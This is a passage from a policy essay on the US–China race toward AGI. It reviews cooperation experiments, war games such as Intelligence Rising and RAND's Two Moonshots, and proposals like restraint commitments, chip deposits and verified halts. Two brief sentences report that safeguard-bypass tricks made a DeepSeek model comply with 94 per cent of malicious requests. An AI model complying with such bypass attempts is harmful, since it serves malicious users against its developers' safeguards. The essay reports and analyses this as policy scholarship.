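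People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though a purely selfish player would not. David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found an average cooperation rate of about 47 per cent. Letting the players talk to each other raised the rate by roughly 40 percentage points, although they usually couldn't enforce their promises. If governments behaved like this, talks between Washington and Beijing would help even in the pessimistic models where every government races. But players in a laboratory have no history of hostility, and they risk far less than governments do by being too trusting.

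John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a trust dilemma in 1990. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. Higher numbers cost more, and everyone's reward depended on the lowest number chosen in the group. The group did best if everyone chose 7, but a player who chose 7 would lose money if even one other person chose a lower number. A developer that takes expensive precautions has a similar problem if one careless rival can cause a disaster for everyone.

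In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number anyone chose fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Pairs who kept playing together did far better, with 12 of 14 settling on 7. Having fewer competitors also helps in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but for a different reason, since players in the experiment don't win by beating each other. The experiment suggests that two governments might restrain themselves even if a dozen companies could not.

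The commitment problem also appeared in a laboratory experiment that Dustin Tingley published in 2011 as *The Dark Side of the Future*. Volunteers repeatedly divided money while their bargaining strength changed. They more often failed to agree when the game was likely to last longer. A longer future usually helps people cooperate, but here it made the coming loss of strength matter more, as Fearon's argument predicts.

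Players in these experiments can lose only a few dollars, which can't reproduce a choice between victory and the risk of a catastrophe. The experiments support the logic of the models better than they support any particular estimate of what a government would do.

### War games about AGI

War games have looser rules than these experiments. The players, often experts or officials, can make up their own strategies, and a moderator decides what happens next. This format helps people notice options that a model leaves out, but it also gives the moderator a lot of influence over the outcome.

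#### Intelligence Rising

Academics have been running a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising since 2019. Players use cards and dice and take the roles of government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), six years of games support the worry that runaway competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology.

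The game's developers based their published conclusions on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. These facilitators often saw races become unstable, and also saw players negotiate international agreements that then came under strain. They weren't neutral observers, because they knew what the game was supposed to teach, and dramatic collapses are easier to remember than careful diplomacy.

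A game in Paris shows how the designers' beliefs can affect the result. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes the game, which had twelve players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and after an hour of play the two nuclear powers were close to war.

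The American players themselves chose to block the chips, which is evidence of how informed people behave when they think they are in a race. But it was the moderator who decided that this made an invasion more likely. He may have been right, since many experts worry about Taiwan for the same reason. China's restrained reaction to the real chip rules of November 2026 doesn't prove him wrong, because those rules were much milder than a complete block.

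War game designers have good reason to make trouble likely, since a game in which AI develops slowly and everyone gets along would not prepare people well for a crisis. But if the rules make AGI powerful, close and visible on the board, most players will try to get it, so the finding that players race partly reflects the rules.

#### RAND's exercises

RAND has run exercises on a larger scale. Girven, writing about the project for its newsletter, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 participant-hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 people per run. He says the aim is to prepare decision-makers rather than predict what they will do.

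The scenario that bears most directly on the first-mover belief is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. The players advise the American president. Intelligence agencies first tell them that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

According to Predd and colleagues, the players questioned whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. Many suggested investing more money and loosening energy regulations. The players also discussed giving companies access to secret government data.

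The players, who were asked to think like senior officials, gave advice that depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. This is the pattern one would expect if the fear of a dangerous race is well founded.

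With about 13 players a run, however, six runs would involve only about 80 people. RAND also chose a scenario that strongly encourages haste, since a Chinese project with a 12-month deadline leaves little time for diplomacy. A ten-year project of the same size might have produced a calmer discussion. The players only made recommendations, so the exercise can't show whether an aggressive American response would have made China back down or attack.

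Another RAND scenario, run four times and described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), casts players as the president's most senior security advisers. It is about working out who is responsible for an attack, not who builds AGI first, so it is more relevant to the danger that a government mistakes an accident for an act of war.

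#### A war game with random assignment

War games could test the first-mover belief properly if designers randomly told some groups that the first AGI would bring permanent dominance and others that rivals would catch up within two years. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a similar design to study a related question with 580 players. Some groups learned that they had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, while others learned that their own system was vulnerable to one.

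Groups that feared being hacked did not rush to use their nuclear weapons first, which is reassuring about how a country might act if it suspected its deterrent was about to fail. But they were more inclined to let subordinates or machines decide when to fire, which could start a war by accident. Groups that had a cyberweapon tended to trust it too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

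If the same held for AI, the leading country would be at least as dangerous as the one behind. Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack also suggests this. But the war-game players were dealing with a specific cyberweapon in an invented crisis, and a superintelligence might frighten a weaker country far more.

### From players to presidents

Public opinion is an unreliable guide to what leaders will do about AI. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling it, but he went on opposing global rules. He may have risked little politically, because few Americans thought that either party was better at dealing with AI, so voters who want a slowdown have no obvious party to vote for.

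War games have matched real behavior in at least one respect. Reid Pauly examined 26 American political and military war games from the Cold War, in which many players were officials or senior officers, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real presidents were too. So experienced people don't necessarily become reckless when they know a crisis is imaginary.

Players in nuclear war games had read about Hiroshima and knew roughly what a nuclear war would be like. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so players in an AGI exercise rely on the designers' description of it, and a president would have to rely on advisers who disagree. A president would also have secret intelligence, an election or a party to think about, and probably more than two hours to decide. Most of these studies tested Americans, and Chinese leaders might reason differently.

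In August 2026 CNAS recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of AGI. Such an exercise could show American officials how badly an attack might go. It would be most informative if some of the players represented China and could retaliate. But if Chinese officials heard about it, they might reasonably wonder whether the United States was learning to avoid a preventive attack or rehearsing one.

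## Proposals for reducing the fear and the race

A government that is considering a race to superintelligence or an attack on a rival's project usually believes that the first to succeed could dominate, that the rival may get there first, that the rival would use its power aggressively, and that the rival won't stop. Weakening any of these beliefs weakens the case for racing or attacking, and the main proposals differ in which belief they would change.

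| Belief | Proposals that might weaken it |
|---|---|
| The first to succeed could dominate | Defences that let a country survive a rival's lead |
| The rival may get there first | A joint international project, or a large lead of one's own |
| The rival would use its power aggressively | Commitments to restraint, or a share in the benefits |
| The rival won't stop | A verified halt |

A large lead reassures only the country that has it, which is why it is the most disputed proposal.

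### Making a rival's lead survivable

The easiest approach is to argue that winning the race is worth less than people think. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, claims that no single threshold in AI gives anyone a decisive or permanent advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through its industries first. It puts the American lead over China at two to three months, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. But an official who expects an intelligence explosion may think even two months is enough for a decisive advantage, and good defences would probably reassure him more than this argument.

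Frelinger and Mueller propose such defences for the United States in their AGI Rideout strategy. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the military abilities that AI might give an adversary. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. A president who thought the country could survive a year of Chinese superiority would have less reason to skip safety tests or bomb a data centre.

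AGI Rideout would do less to calm China. Chinese officials might mistake American countermeasures for preparations to attack. They might also decide they had to stop the American project before its new protection was finished, so the strategy could be most dangerous while the United States was still carrying it out.

Mazarr would supplement the defences with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the reverse of mutual assured AI malfunction. The United States would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which for him includes dispersing data centres, protecting power grids and practising how to keep services running when computers fail. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

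The United States and China could both follow this plan, because each can stay no more than three months behind the other, but they cannot both be a year ahead.

The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, the other would have little time to adapt its defences. But much of the preparation would be useful even if he is wrong about the pace, because it would help a country handle the series of smaller emergencies he expects, such as a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

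### Promising not to use an overwhelming advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They see such restraint as serving the United States' own interests rather than as a favour to China, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if the country was likely to win.

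The United States may not need to convince China completely. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would get it, and the same chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives 51 per cent. In the earlier illustration of when an attack looks worthwhile, an open strike made sense above 40 per cent and covert sabotage above 20 per cent. If American commitments reduced only the last figure, from 80 to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 32 per cent. China would no longer have reason to launch an open strike, although it might still try sabotage.

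Patell and Guest describe two problems that make such commitments hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold after the United States has become far stronger. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt any government now, but it might hardly matter once AI had made the country many times richer. The type shift problem is that intentions change. An aggressive president may succeed a cautious one, or the cautious one may become more ambitious once domination looks easy.

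#### Costly signals

A government can try to make its promises believable by accepting a loss. The simplest way is to promise in public, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest calculate when this is enough. If an aggressive government would gain V by dominating its rival and lose m by breaking its word, it keeps its word only if m is at least V. With V at 100 and m at 30, it would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack, and its rival can predict this.

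Breaking a promise to China might well do little reputational damage. American voters may not punish a president for it, especially if the United States gains, and other countries may be too weak to punish a dominant power.

Making a sacrifice in advance is even less convincing. The United States could scrap some expensive weapons to show good faith, but the weapons would be gone whether it later behaved well or badly. An aggressive government would gladly make the same sacrifice, because avoiding a war now gives it the chance to dominate later, so its rival learns nothing from it. Expenses that continue whatever the government does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same flaw.

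It is more promising to pay a cost that the government can recover only by behaving well.

#### Chips as a deposit

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back a commitment by keeping many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Americans would use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the commitment.

The deposit would still work fairly well if a government's intentions changed. A new president who wanted to dominate China would stand to lose the same chips as his predecessor. He could stop sending new chips or try to bring back the old ones, but China would probably notice, which would give it some warning.

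It works much less well when power is shifting. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and the chips are worth 30, the government will sacrifice them. The deposit would also become a smaller share of the total over time. If the host held 30 per cent of American chips and the total number then doubled twice, the same chips would make up only 7.5 per cent. The two sides could agree on a share instead of a number, but then the United States would have to keep sending more of its most valuable equipment abroad.

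A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack on China, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. But by then the United States might already have used the chips to design the weapons it needed, and no longer care much about losing them.

So the deposit would not reassure a Chinese government that was certain of both American dominance and aggression. It might be enough for one that seriously doubted either. The United States would also take a risk, because the host could seize the chips even if Washington kept its promise.

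#### Ruling out aggression

Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees," which would make aggression impossible, or at least extremely difficult. For example, the United States could build AI that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuses to do so even when the president asks. It could also build missiles that disable themselves if they enter a rival's airspace. A truly permanent guarantee would solve both problems, since neither greater power nor new intentions could undo it.

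Nobody knows how to provide such a guarantee. People still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Even if the technology worked, China would have to check that the American systems it knew about had the right limits and that there were no secret systems without them. An AI that refused to design weapons might still discover a material that made better weapons possible.

The guarantee would also have to hold when AI systems build their successors, as in Delaney's idea of an AI that blocks any new AI without the same rule. But developers would then be deliberately creating AI whose aims people could not change, and being able to correct an AI's aims is one of the main ways to keep it safe.

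Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures that are available sooner. For example, developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter, because a 2014 bill on consultation covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by autonomous drones might not meet either condition. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire, because a rival might take them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

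### Building it together, sharing the benefits, or stopping

If the United States and China built superintelligence together, neither would need to fear that the other would build it first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams also makes a race safer. The main difficulty is deciding who controls the joint project and who gives up an advantage first.

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. It offered to give up its own bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. If the United States were ahead in AI, it would probably also want working inspections before it shared its best models, while China would want access to the models before it let inspectors in. Each country might also keep a secret project going and use what it learned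 from the joint one.

A less ambitious proposal is to share the benefits. Each country would build its own AI, but the winner would agree to give the others some of the resulting wealth, medicines or computing power. This would make coming second less frightening, and in models of the race, that makes developers more careful.

But a promise to share later faces the commitment problem. An offer to share now is more credible, since the other side can count the chips or use the models it receives. Sharing now also helps the other side catch up, so the leader has to weaken its own position to make the offer credible. And money may not reassure a government that fears for its survival.

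In a trust dilemma, both sides may be racing only because each believes the other won't stop. A verified halt would address that belief. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause before negotiations, partly to show China that it is serious. If China were determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

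The main difficulty is making sure nobody has a secret project, and it gets worse every year. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a dangerous system that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres unless the agreement also stopped research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect.

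Negotiations could also take longer than the American lead lasts. The first nuclear arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate. The United States would need either a much faster agreement, perhaps starting from its current AI dialogue with China, or a way to pause without losing its lead.

### The case for a large lead

A joint project or a verified halt needs China's consent. Amodei and Buchanan would start with a step the United States and its allies can take alone, which is to build a large lead and use it to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety.

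*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, describes how the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

A larger lead would allow more care, as in the race models. Anthropic expects that under close competition, companies would release models without proper tests and governments would hesitate to regulate.

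It also matters who would lead if the United States didn't. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The paper also warns about what the Chinese Communist Party could do with a well-behaved AI. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and some of those people refuse, but powerful AI might do the work without them.

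The lead seems achievable because China is short of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these arguments, but they could still be right.

ChinaTalk gives two reasons to doubt critics' assumption that China would keep going and overtake American companies during a slowdown. First, Chinese companies save time by following American ones closely. Without American work to follow, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. Second, if American companies held back each new model for six extra months, their Chinese competitors would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

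The other reason is that each improvement in AI requires several times as much computing power as the last. If each new generation needs ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about 0.3 of a generation. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, so the United States might be able to regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

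#### How much safety a lead can buy

A two-year lead might be enough if Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But if the work needs many years, as Lifland and his colleagues think, the United States couldn't realistically get a long enough lead and would need China's cooperation.

Smaller precautions would cause shorter delays. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These estimates come from a model and are uncertain, but a country that was a year ahead would still be well ahead after such a delay.

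A lead helps only if whoever holds it uses it to slow down. The summary of an interview with Buchanan in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* says that a lead in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety". Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A president could accept that condition and slow down, or accept it and keep racing on the grounds that the lead was still too small. The plan would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would then do more slowly.

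### When the lead is what the rival fears

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks, in effect, how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. An American lead could make Americans more careful, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that they were about to lose their independence. They could then take more risks to catch up, or try to sabotage the American project. In the race models, the side that is behind often determines how dangerous the race becomes.

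Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan for a slowdown an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". State newspapers would probably criticise many American proposals, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because it then has more influence over how China handles safety. Anthropic also expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. It says it hopes for peaceful relations and has nothing against the Chinese people. Buchanan focuses more on how the United States should behave. The publisher's description of *The Bitter Struggle*, by Buchanan and Collins, presents the contest as one that democracies must not lose, but adds that how they win may matter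 most.

The point about influence is plausible, because a country that can't catch up has more reason to accept limits on everyone. The Soviet Union might have bargained differently in 1946 if it had expected the American nuclear monopoly to last. The point about deterrence is weaker. A strong country can deter an attack by showing that it would win, but a preventive attacker acts because it expects to be even weaker later. China's restrained response to chip controls so far is some evidence for Amodei and Buchanan, though the American lead has been much smaller than the one they want.

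*2028* is unlikely to reassure Chinese readers. In its good scenario, the American lead is "commanding and expanding", and China takes until 2029 or 2030 to get the abilities that American models have in 2028. A lead that kept growing would look like the start of permanent dominance, even if Anthropic wanted it only to buy time.

Each side could adopt parts of the other's proposals. A leader would be less frightening if it slowed down visibly, let outsiders verify the slowdown, and accepted some of the commitments that Patell and Guest describe, instead of only asking for trust. It would have to give up some secrecy and freedom of action, which would be hard for politicians who think of the lead as victory to accept.

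### Talking differently about AI

People who worry about the first-mover belief often ask officials and journalists to stop talking about a race. Transformer argues that the story of a race with China distorts the debate in both countries and makes them less likely to cooperate. Even Anthropic has published a paper objecting to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the same paper warns of "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race" and ends by supporting people who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

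There is good evidence that labels can affect cooperation in simple games. In an experiment published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds initially cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, compared with about one-third when the experimenters called it the Wall Street Game.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found a similar effect in Sweden, but it disappeared when the second player could see what the first had done. This suggests that the name changed what players expected of each other, rather than how much they wanted to cooperate. If governments behave similarly, race talk does the most harm when they can't see what their rivals are doing, and inspections would help more than changing the vocabulary.

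The evidence about AI itself is weaker. Everyone in Zhang's experiment had read that an arms race was starting, so the experiment can't show the effect of not mentioning one. The complaint in Shanghai about the Action Plan's first line came from one person. None of this shows that a government would slow down if its rival stopped talking about a race.

Changing the language takes little effort, and it might help officials who already want to cooperate. But a government that dropped the word "race" while it kept tightening chip controls and building larger data centres would probably not reassure anyone, because its rivals would judge it by what it was building.
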